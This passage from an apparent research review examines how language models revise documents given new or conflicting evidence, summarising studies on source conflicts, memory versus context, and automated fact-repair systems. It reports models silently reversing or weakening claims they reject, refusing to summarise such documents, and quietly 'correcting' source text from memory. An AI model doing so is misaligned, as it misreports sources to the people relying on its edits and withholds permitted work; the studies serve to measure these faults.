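The Wikipedia articles in other languages were parallel accounts of the same subject. Martin and Van Durme's second experiment used independent documents, which can overlap or disagree. These came from RAGTIME, a collection of report requests with relevant documents in several languages. A model wrote a report from one batch of documents, then updated it using a second batch. Martin and Van Durme supplied both batches directly, so the model did not search for documents.

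The documents were divided in three ways. In the "later" setting, the second batch contained the more recently published half. The "conflict" setting separated conflicting documents, such as one that gave an election margin as 2.7% and another that gave it as 3%. The "even" setting balanced the number of facts across batches.

Martin and Van Durme compared filtered claims with raw text and with regeneration, which discards the old report and writes a new one from all the documents. They left out the unfiltered claims, which were too long to fit in the model's input.

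| Setting | Method | Precision | First-batch facts | Second-batch facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later | Regeneration | 0.882 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
| Later | Raw text | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.632 |
| Later | Filtered claims | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.682 |
| Conflict | Regeneration | 0.875 | 0.456 | 0.286 |
| Conflict | Raw text | 0.666 | 0.625 | 0.429 |
| Conflict | Filtered claims | 0.811 | 0.782 | 0.571 |
| Even | Regeneration | 0.862 | 0.558 | 0.326 |
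| Even | Raw text | 0.692 | 0.739 | 0.537 |
| Even | Filtered claims | 0.841 | 0.856 | 0.632 |

Filtered claims did better than raw text on every measure in every setting, and precision improved more than it did on Wikipedia. With raw text, the documents did not support between 31% and 38% of the claims in the updated reports.

Regeneration was the most precise method, but it incorporated the fewest facts. Its reports were 1.2 times as long as the first versions, compared with 4.7 times for filtered claims. In the even setting, 13.8% of claims were unsupported after regeneration and 15.9% with filtered claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the filtered reports would contain more than four times as many unsupported claims. A reader who wants completeness would probably accept that, but someone who has to check every statement might not.

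The column for first-batch facts counts facts taken from the second batch as well as facts preserved from the original report. The original reports contained only 42% to 45% of the first-batch facts, and every method ended up with more because the second batch repeated some of them. A revision could therefore delete an old sentence and get its fact back from a new document.

In the conflict setting, the raw-text method included fewer second-batch facts than in the other two settings. Martin and Van Durme suggest that it left out new information because it had to settle disagreements while writing. The evidence for this is weak, because the second batch added an average of only 0.5 new facts and some of the documents complemented each other instead of disagreeing. The filtered method also included fewer facts in this setting, though the drop was smaller.

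### Withholding claims that conflict

Martin and Van Durme leave conflicts to a person because settling them means deciding which source to trust, a problem nobody has solved in general. Their experiments had no human reviewer, so the conflicting claims stayed out of the text.

Withholding conflicting evidence protects a correct document from a bad source, but it leaves a stale claim in place when the new source is right. In the museum example, the method would withhold the evidence for 18 galleries because it contradicts the article's count of 12. It would include the opening of a new wing in May 2026, which contradicts nothing in the article. The revised article would then announce the new wing but still give the old number of galleries. Conflicting claims are often the main reason a document needs an update, so withholding them without a reviewer can leave the outdated claims uncorrected.

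The precision scores do not reflect this drawback. On Wikipedia, they covered only added sentences. For the reports, a claim needed support from only one of the two batches of documents, so an outdated claim supported by an old document counted as correct. Martin and Van Durme did not test whether human reviewers resolve the conflicts quickly or accurately.

A stale claim can also mislead other systems that later use the document as a source. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan et al., 2025) tested open models on questions whose answers had changed on Wikipedia. Adding an outdated passage to a current one lowered performance by at least 20%, even though the prompt gave the dates and told the models to prefer the latest information.

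Withholding also works only if the model detects the conflict. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, gave 14 open models two accounts of the same subject and asked them to extract what the accounts shared, what conflicted and what appeared in only one. The best model scored 48.6 out of 100 for conflicts, on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false ones. It scored 87.3 for recognising a conflict when the two statements were already paired, so most of the difficulty was in finding the statements that belonged together.

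Martin and Van Durme's labelling task is easier, because the model starts with a specific claim and only has to search the document for its counterpart. But if it misses the counterpart, it will label a conflicting claim as absent and add it, leaving both the old claim and the new one in the document.

Two new sources can also disagree about something the document doesn't mention. Suppose one newspaper reports that the museum's new wing cost $30 million and another reports $35 million. Each label describes how a claim compares with the old article, which gives no cost, so both figures count as absent and both go to the model that rewrites the section.

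### Letting the model decide, or describing the disagreement

Automatically giving new evidence priority would avoid the delay of human review, but a model may not follow that rule even when the prompt states it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaced a lower-numbered one about the same fact. With the latest statement and three unrelated ones in the prompt, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error repeated the outdated value. A revision prompt contains the same kind of pair, the old document and the new evidence. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the old statement from that of the model's training,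 because many of the outdated values were true in the real world and the replacements were invented.

An official record of which document replaces which should make the choice easier, but only if the record is complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. In 24 cases, the cited standard had a replacement that the record did not list. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these outdated citations when it had only the texts, but just 1 when it also had the record. Warning the models that the record was incomplete helped Gemini and GPT-5.5 catch most of the citations they had missed because of it, but also led to some false alarms.

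A document can also report both sides of a disagreement. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying Wikipedia's neutral-point-of-view policy, the encyclopedia's editors aim to describe a controversy without resolving it, and to reflect the number and significance of the sources on each side. An article can do this with the two estimates of the wing's cost by attributing each to the newspaper that gave it. This approach works less well for the gallery count, which needs dates instead.

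Models often fail to report both sides when sources conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models conflicting passages and asked for short reports. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute barely changed that share, which went from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4-Mini and from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B. The measure is somewhat harsh, because splitting a balanced sentence into separate claims can make each half look one-sided. Even so, the result shows a weakness in ordinary precision scores, which accept a claim if any source supports it.

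Repetition can change which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables about invented people, places and products. Most models preferred a government source to a social media user. When two social media users made the same claim in separate tables, all the models switched to that claim. Showing one user's table twice had almost the same effect. When a single table named both users, the models still preferred the government source. An instruction to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preference.

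News reports often copy one another, so an editor model that reads them as raw text may give a repeated mistake extra weight. Merging identical claims into one entry that lists its sources should reduce that effect without hiding how many sources agree. Schuster and colleagues caution that duplicates are harder to find in real documents than in their tables, and they warn against merging claims without regard to who made each one.

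## When the supplied text contradicts what the model learned

An editor model's sources may all agree with each other and still contradict its parametric memory. If the invented museum were famous, its old count of 12 galleries would appear many times in the training text. The evidence for 18 galleries would then contradict both the old article and what the model learned in training.

The model may write the figure it learned, such as 12 galleries, even when the evidence correctly gives a different one. It may also copy a misprint from the evidence, such as 180 galleries, despite having learned a more accurate figure. An instruction to trust the evidence addresses the first error but lets misprints through, while an instruction to trust memory brings back outdated facts.

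*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews research on attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Early work found that some heads promote facts from the prompt and others promote memorised ones. Later experiments found that heads can swap these roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

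### How often models follow a contradicting text

Early experiments seemed to disagree about how often models follow the supplied text over what they learned, as Jeripity Venkata (2026) recounts in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages and found that models kept their learned answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models followed the passages about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the passages, because swapping one name leaves the surrounding text describing the original person or place.

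Jeripity Venkata then tested newer models on 450 questions, many about creative works, such as who directed a film. Before each question, a single sentence in the prompt gave a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In this setting, all five models in the study kept the correct answer more often when the subject had more Wikipedia readers.

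A revision prompt also contains both the old answer and the new one, though the old answer comes from the document rather than the model. If the same effect occurs there, outdated claims about famous subjects will be the hardest to update. The models also followed the false sentence less often when told to use their own knowledge. The rate fell from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

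### Restoring true names that the text had changed

These experiments used direct questions about the disputed fact. A model rewriting a page isn't asked about any particular fact, and it may change a name in passing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, tested this by replacing names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones and asking models to summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. In their illustration, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the model's summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, which is true but misreports the essay.

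Li and colleagues made the false names in two ways. In the "soft" method, they represented a name as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, added random noise and picked the nearest word in a fixed vocabulary. In the "hard" method, they prompted a language model for a different name of the same type and similar length, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. A program counted a restoration whenever the output contained the true name and not the false one.

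In summaries of texts with soft replacements, GPT-4o restored 5.35% of the names. The rate was 11.81% for names in the first quarter of the text, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. These percentages are shares of all names in the text, and the summaries left out 83% of those names. Of the names that GPT-4o mentioned in either form, it restored about 32%, with 41% in the first quarter and 21% in the last. Most of the twelvefold difference between the first and last quarters therefore comes from summaries mentioning few names from the end. An editor model is supposed to keep nearly every name, so the share among mentioned names is the better guide for revision.

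Repeated names also inflate the effect of position. With hard replacements, excluding names that occur more than once lowered GPT-4o's rate from 4.39% to 1.67% in the first quarter but left it at 0.64% in the last. One of the paper's tables suggests that only the first appearance of a repeated name was false. If so, the model could have copied the true name from later in the text without using its memory.

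Larger models generally restored more names. In summaries with soft replacements, GPT-4o's rate was nearly twice GPT-4o-mini's 2.81%, and Llama-3.1-8B's 4.78% was more than twice Llama-3.2-1B's 1.88%. This fits the idea that a model has to know a fact before it can restore it. But size isn't the only factor, because o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest rate, 7.65%.

Rephrasing is closer to revision because the model was told to rephrase the text "while preserving its meaning". The table gives percentages of all replaced names.

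| Model | Soft: true name restored | Soft: false name kept | Soft: neither name | Hard: true name restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.47 | 41.62 | 46.33 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.37 | 53.65 | 39.10 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.39 | 56.18 | 40.38 | 1.52 |
| o4-mini | 4.98 | 56.79 | 36.36 | 3.09 |
| o1 | 0.45 | 38.06 | 61.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.44 | 32.62 | 60.22 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.21 | 40.78 | 57.10 | 1.35 |

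Among the names it mentioned, GPT-4o restored about one in five of the soft replacements but one in 25 of the hard ones. The soft method replaces even a long name with a single word, so the result may look like an error that needs correcting, while a hard replacement reads naturally. Plausible mistakes in real documents are probably more like the hard replacements, so the lower rate is probably more realistic.

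However, most real documents contain only a few errors. When Li and colleagues replaced names in just one part of the text, GPT-4o restored more of the soft replacements: 18.0% in the first quarter, 16.6% in the middle and 13.7% in the last quarter. The true names elsewhere may have made the subject easier to recognise. For hard replacements, the rates were 4.4%, 3.4% and 2.9%.

A one-line instruction to use only the given text, not the model's own knowledge, roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in summaries with soft replacements. Li and colleagues report this only for summaries, so it may not hold for rephrasing or revision.

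### Claims that a model rejects

Models newer than GPT-4o also change what a source claims. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other a claim they reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The models then summarised each document.

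Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99.0% of the accepted claims faithfully but only 66.7% of the rejected ones. The figures were 99.1% and 78.6% for GPT-4o, and 99.0% and 83.2% for DeepSeek-V3. When the prompt asked for the conclusion "exactly as it is stated", Claude's gap between accepted and rejected claims widened from 32 to 45 percentage points.

An editor would notice some of these failures, such as a refusal, but could easily miss a reversed claim. On health misinformation, false science and social prejudice, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents that made rejected claims and reversed the claim without notice in only 1.3%. On the same topics, a version of the open model Tulu-3 70B reversed the claim without notice in 46.9%. Before preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that were rated as better, Tulu did so in 6.2%.

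Seven models also summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Depending on the model, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but nearly all of the errors were milder than reversing a claim. The most common error was weakening a claim, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "claims". An editor model that weakens sound evidence in this way distorts it, even if every name and number is correct.

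Most revisions don't involve such notorious falsehoods, and the gap nearly disappeared on contested questions where the models had no firm answer. But one of the rejected claims was that somebody had proved that P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. If a breakthrough like that happened after a model's training ended, the model could also reject a true report of it.

### Whether a silent true correction is a fault

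There is a reasonable case for letting an editor model correct errors it recognises. A reader who looks up Confucius wants the right country and century. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that overlooked errors in newspapers and teaching materials can cause serious problems. It seems unreasonable for a model to keep an obvious mistake just because nobody supplied evidence against it.

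A model can restore an outdated fact in the same way as a true one. A model trained before Holli Sullivan, the politician in *FRUIT*, became Indiana's secretary of state could wrongly change her new office back to her old one. Evidence newer than the training data is the most likely to contradict what the model learned.

Some errors should stay in a document. If the mayor wrongly told a reporter that the museum opened in 1898, the quotation has to keep that date, although the article can give the right one beside it. A court transcript records what a witness claimed, whether or not it was true. Zahraei and colleagues argue that clinical notes should likewise preserve the symptoms a patient reports, even when they conflict with medical knowledge. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026), a study of repairing scanned historical texts, allows a system to restore the intended words but not to add, remove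 or modernise content, and reports that language models don't keep to this limit by default. Li and colleagues did not test legal or clinical texts, so their rates may not apply there.

Whether the error should stay in the final text depends on the document, but changing it silently is a fault either way, because it leaves the reviewer with an unsupported claim that is easy to miss. It is better to leave the wording alone and flag the suspected error separately. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of correcting professional writing in Chinese, uses a similar prompt that tells the model to quote each wrong passage exactly beside the proposed correction and to leave uncertain cases alone.

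Flagging takes reviewers' time, and a model with outdated knowledge will flag some correct evidence, but this usually does less harm than a wrong change that nobody notices. Telling a model to keep to the evidence can also discourage flagging. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim and adds a clearly separate note of doubt. When they told models to be faithful and add no knowledge, opinion or judgment, most models improved, but five of 15 got worse. Gemma-3 12B, for instance, had often added such notes, which the instruction forbade. A prompt that tells an editor model to keep to the evidence should therefore also let it flag doubtful claims separately.

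### Accepting false evidence

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured how often models accept false evidence, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. Another language model wrote a passage supporting a false answer to each question. The basic prompt allowed the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and told them to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted.

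GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 42.7% of the time on events from before its training data ended, and 92.0% of the time on later events. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 33.9% to 80.5%. Memory therefore helped these two models reject much of the false evidence about older events, but helped little with recent events because they rarely knew the answer.

Asking a model to check the supplied text can increase its errors. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told the models to assess the passage's reliability, then either answer from it or decline to answer. On the older events, GPT-5.1's rate of planted answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. Most of the new errors replaced answers that had been correct under the basic prompt. The new prompt also gave the passage priority, and a fluent false passage could evidently pass the check. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1's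 accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

Another prompt warned the model that the passage might be misleading and told it to put its own knowledge first. On the older events, this recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt, depending on the model, and changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point. The prompt seems useful for questions about settled facts, but it is a risky default for revision because it favours memory when the document needs newer information. An editor model can't be relied on to recognise false reports of recent events, so someone has to judge the sources before it writes.

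### Whether the cited evidence made a difference

A model can also give the answer its evidence supports without using that evidence, if it had already learned the answer. Its citation will look correct either way. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing the evidence, a method called Fact-Ablated Evaluation.

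The model receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or give too little information, and cites the sentences it relied on. The experimenters then delete the cited sentences and ask again, for four rounds. If the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and the only sentence that supports it has been deleted, the model should switch to "not enough information". The correct verdict for every claim in the test was "support" or "refute", so accuracy should fall to zero once no evidence is left.

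The table shows results for claims about Wikipedia content. The last two columns give the share of each model's original accuracy that remained.

| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | Share left after one removal | Share left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
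| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training on the task | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on memory than on the evidence. That seems too strong for Gemini and Qwen, which dropped nearly all their verdicts by the fourth round. A model may also be right to keep its verdict after one sentence is removed, because another sentence can support the same claim. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this leftover evidence makes the effect of memory hard to isolate.

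Leftover evidence is a less convincing explanation for the Llama model with ordinary training. It was the most accurate model in the table, yet it kept 89% of that accuracy after four rounds of evidence removal. Its training examples always included the evidence and never had "not enough information" as the right answer, so it may have learned not to give that answer. But about 86% of its verdicts were correct at the end, far more than it would be likely to get by guessing between two options. Training on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without, almost eliminated the problem and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

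*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found a similar tendency in question answering. It gave models the same question with and without enough text to answer it. They were more prone to answer when they should have declined than to decline when they should have answered. The paper links this to models using knowledge from their training.

Neither test involved writing or revising a document, so the percentages don't apply to revision, but the same method can be used there. A user who suspects that an editor model wrote a new claim from memory can remove the supporting evidence and run the revision again. If the claim reappears, and nothing else in the prompt supports it, it probably came from training. Because a model can produce a claim without the source, a citation beside the claim is weak evidence that the model used that source.

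### Evidence that should change a degree of confidence

New evidence can make a judgment in a document more or less likely to be true without settling it. An intelligence report may call an election delay "unlikely", and a new announcement may justify changing that to "possible". *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduces EvolveCast, a test for this kind of change. It contains 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, based on 203 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

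Each model estimated the probability of an event without the news (p₀) and then with it (pₜ). Yuan and colleagues compared the change in the model's estimate, Δp = pₜ − p₀, with the change in the combined forecast of Metaculus users over the same period. They did not use the eventual outcome as the standard, because an event that happens may still have been only 60% likely on the evidence available at the time.

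The models often changed their forecasts too little or in the wrong direction. The best model matched the direction of the human change (up, down or no real change) in 35% of cases, about the rate expected from random guessing among three options. Supplying all the earlier news as well as the latest item lowered agreement for the two larger reasoning models, from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%. When the models were asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, agreement for one of these two rose from 34% to 49%. Turning the news into a change of the right size seems to have been harder than judging its direction.

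These results are weak evidence about the best current models, since the largest model tested had only about eight billion parameters. The comparison with human forecasters is also imperfect, because the models gave their main estimates on a scale from 1 to 10, which can't record a shift of a few percentage points, and the forecasters may have reacted to information beyond the one news item. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the influence of the training data keeps the models' estimates from changing, but they did not test that explanation.

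EvolveCast is most relevant to revising risk assessments, medical advice and other documents where much of the meaning depends on words such as "likely". An editor model might add the new evidence to such a document correctly but leave the conclusion as confident as before. The results are much less relevant to a claim like the museum's gallery count, where the evidence replaces one number with another.

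## Correcting unsupported statements in an existing draft

Some drafts are unreliable before any new evidence arrives. The faulty museum revision gave an unsourced price of $40 million for the new wing, and the next model to edit that article would start with a draft containing that claim. Repairing such a draft reverses the usual order of work, because the system starts with the claims and has to look for evidence about each one. It then has to decide what to do if the evidence disagrees with a claim or if it finds none.

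### Searching for evidence about a draft

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described a method of repair that researchers still use as a comparison. It needs only the finished text, so it can work on the output of any language model. A second model, PaLM, writes the questions, compares answers and makes the edits:

1. PaLM writes questions covering everything in the draft that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
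2. The system enters each question into Google Search, cuts five of the resulting pages into passages of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. PaLM states the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the passage implies, then judges whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM picks out the words to change and rewrites the draft. If they agree, the draft stays as it is.
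5. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the text's length.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for every question, each time on the latest version of the draft. In one example in PaLM's prompt, a draft states that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The question "How often do your nostrils switch?" leads to an article that gives a figure of about two hours, so the edit replaces the number and leaves the other sentences unchanged.

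Searching with neutral questions can avoid evidence that merely repeats the draft. Gao and colleagues searched with a draft's own sentence, which said that California produces the most peaches, and found an article that repeated the claim. When they searched with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article that named South Carolina.

The agreement test in step 3 prevents needless edits. Without it, PaLM changed a sentence about a starfish after reading a passage about how marine species spread in ships' ballast water. It replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water", although the passage did not contradict the draft.

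Step 5 has a size limit because PaLM sometimes produced text that was close to the evidence but far from the draft. The limit also makes it hard to remove a whole invented sentence, since most sentences are longer than 50 characters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it finds no support for. If the search found nothing about the cost of the museum's wing, the $40 million figure would probably stay in the draft.

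### Scoring attribution and preservation

RARR's two main scores measure how well the evidence supports the revised text and how much of the draft is left.

Attribution (A) is the share of sentences in the revised text that human annotators judge to be fully supported by the retrieved evidence. Preservation (P) is I × max(1 − d/n, 0), where I is 1 if annotators judge that the revision completely preserves the draft's intent, and 0 otherwise. The draft has n characters, and d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the revision. The harmonic mean, 2AP/(A + P), combines the two scores and is low if either one is low.

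Suppose a draft has four sentences of 50 characters each, and the evidence supports two of them. The table shows scores for four possible results, assuming annotators judge that the first three preserve the intent.

| Result | Attribution | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft unchanged | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One sentence corrected by changing 20 characters | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
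| Both unsupported sentences deleted | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Whole draft replaced by a retrieved page | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If revisions were scored on attribution alone, deleting the draft's claims or replacing the draft with a source page would rank highest. A pasted page always gets a full score because it supports its own sentences. Deletion also scores well because a shorter text has fewer claims that can lack support.

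### Two editors with the same evidence

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, a 2021 editor trained on Wikipedia claims, and gave both the evidence from RARR's search. Language models wrote the drafts, which included 150 answers to factual questions (Natural Questions), 150 chains of reasoning (StrategyQA) and 150 conversational replies (QReCC). The table gives percentages. The rows for unedited drafts follow from the formula.

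| Drafts | Editor | Attribution | Intent fully preserved | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | none | 35.4 | 100 | 100 | 52.3 |
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | RARR | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | none | 24.5 | 100 | 100 | 39.4 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| StrategyQA | RARR | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
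| QReCC | none | 13.2 | 100 | 100 | 23.3 |
| QReCC | EFEC | 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| QReCC | RARR | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

On Natural Questions, EFEC raised attribution by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0. But EFEC fully preserved the intent of only 16.0% of the drafts, while RARR did so for 90.0%. EFEC was trained on single sentences, and it often cut a longer draft down to one. For example, a draft about an Indian pay commission named the commission's head, correctly said it was created in 2014 and wrongly said it reported in 2016. EFEC returned only a sentence saying that the commission was created in 2014. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept everything else.

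RARR beats EFEC by much more than it beats leaving the draft alone. On Natural Questions its harmonic mean was 57.0, against 52.3 for no editing, and more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. Better results were possible, since Gao and colleagues edited 30 of these drafts by hand until the evidence supported every sentence and still scored 88% on preservation.

### Suggesting edits to a person

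In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) built a tool for a narrower task, in which the source document is already available and a person accepts or rejects each change. For each sentence of a summary, the tool's model lists the document sentences that support it and writes a corrected version. The user sees this evidence beside the proposed change. The model learned from Wikipedia summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible.

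Human raters tested GenAudit on eight language models' summaries of news articles, medical consultations and Reddit posts. About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong. GenAudit found 40% of these, and 95% of the words it flagged were wrong. GPT-4, prompted with four examples, found about the same share of errors, but only 28.5% of the words it flagged were wrong. It also edited more heavily, deleting nearly 6% of the words in the summaries and adding nearly 9%.

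Users who would rather see more possible errors can raise GenAudit's threshold to get more edits. The model writes its corrected sentence token by token, and a low probability for a token suggests that another word might fit the document better. The program finds the first token whose probability falls below the threshold and substitutes the next most likely one. The model completes the sentence from there, and the program keeps only the change at that point before moving on.

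Raising the threshold increased the share of errors found from about 40% to 60%, but the share of flagged words that were wrong fell from 95% to 40%. In a set of summaries with 1,000 wrong words, the original threshold would flag 400 of them, along with about 20 correct words. The higher threshold would flag 600, along with 900 correct words. A reviewer might tolerate those false alarms in a medical summary, but a program that automatically applied every edit would damage the text.

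In a separate study, four people had three minutes to look for errors in each news summary. They found 62.2% of the errors without GenAudit and 79.4% with it. Krishna and colleagues had chosen the four best performers from 23 candidates and had used a language model to insert the errors, so the improvement might be larger or smaller for ordinary reviewers working on natural errors.

### Training on inserted errors

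The best way to correct a claim depends on what is wrong with it. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes six types of error, which its editing model, FAVA, labels as it corrects them.

| Type | What is wrong | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | a name, date or number | replace it |
| Relation | a verb, preposition or adjective | replace it |
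| Sentence | the whole statement contradicts the evidence | remove it |
| Invented | the thing described doesn't exist | remove it |
| Subjective | an opinion presented as fact | remove it |
| Unverifiable | no evidence confirms or contradicts the claim | remove or mark it |

Entity errors made up 48% of the errors that annotators found in answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. An editor that only swaps names and numbers would leave most of the other errors uncorrected.

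Mishra and colleagues trained FAVA on about 35,000 faulty texts with known corrections, which they made by inserting errors. For most of these texts, ChatGPT first rewrote a Wikipedia passage in another style, such as a blog post. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then added errors one type at a time and marked each error. FAVA received the draft with the marks removed, along with the original passage and four other Wikipedia paragraphs, and learned to mark, label and repair the errors.

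Each training example included the passage that the correct text came from, unlike many of the Wikipedia edits in *FRUIT*. In use, however, a search may miss the right page, which can make a true claim look invented. Mishra and colleagues report that FAVA remained weak on invented and unverifiable claims, which often require searching many documents.

A test of FAVA's edits to biographies measured the share of atomic claims that Wikipedia supports. The edits raised this share from 42.5% to 51.8% for biographies by Alpaca 13B, a small open model, and from 66.7% to 70.0% for those by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT edited its own biographies with retrieved evidence, the share fell to 62.7%. This measure doesn't penalise lost content, so deletion may account for some of FAVA's gain.

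FAVA's gains depended heavily on the evidence it received. In a further test on the Alpaca biographies, it gained 1.7 points with one retrieved document, 4.5 with five, and 7.6 with four plus the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article.

FAVA did much worse on the summaries from the GenAudit study. Krishna and colleagues report that it flagged only 14% of the wrong words, and that fewer than a third of the words it flagged were wrong. An editor trained on one kind of inserted error may not work well on other texts.

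### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three repairs on the same 916 answers that a detector had flagged. After a model checked each claim against the source, the system deleted the rejected claims, replaced them with source text, or had a small model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system tried a simpler repair, with deletion as the last resort. The second column of results uses Llama-3.1-70B's judgments.

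| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the statement removed both facts, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison". Replacement worked badly on a restaurant review, where it swapped a claim about the ambiance for a complaint about the menu. The table lists that claim as kept.

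Two other judges ranked the repairs in the same order but disagreed widely about how many answers were faulty. The system also changed 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked as free of errors. Of the rejected claims that could be compared with the human annotations, only about 40% overlapped with a marked error, so deletion probably removed many sound claims.

Newer models do better when the task is more restricted. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 on answers that cited pages of a supplied document. The models checked each claim against the text and image of its cited page. The system kept the claim if that page supported it, corrected the page number if a nearby page did, and otherwise usually deleted the claim. The main version never rewrote a claim, which gave the model less room to introduce errors, as EDIT5's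 copy markers did.

The share of correct citations rose from 34% to between 87% and 90%, and about 92% of the correct claims were kept. An adapted version of RARR reached only 36.8%, but the comparison favors AtomCite because the only fault in 362 of the 610 faulty cases was a wrong page number, and RARR was originally designed to change claims.

### When the correction is the error

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tracks individual claims through a repair system similar to RARR. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and checked them against retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims, with up to three rounds of correction. The process was run three times with each of four search settings,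 producing 1,920 final answers.

The checker rejected 606 claims in the first round, but only 284 (47%) were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guideline. The rest followed a different source or a different version of the guideline. Masimov and colleagues grouped repeated claims, then recorded what happened to each.

| Final result | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
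| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the rejection | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

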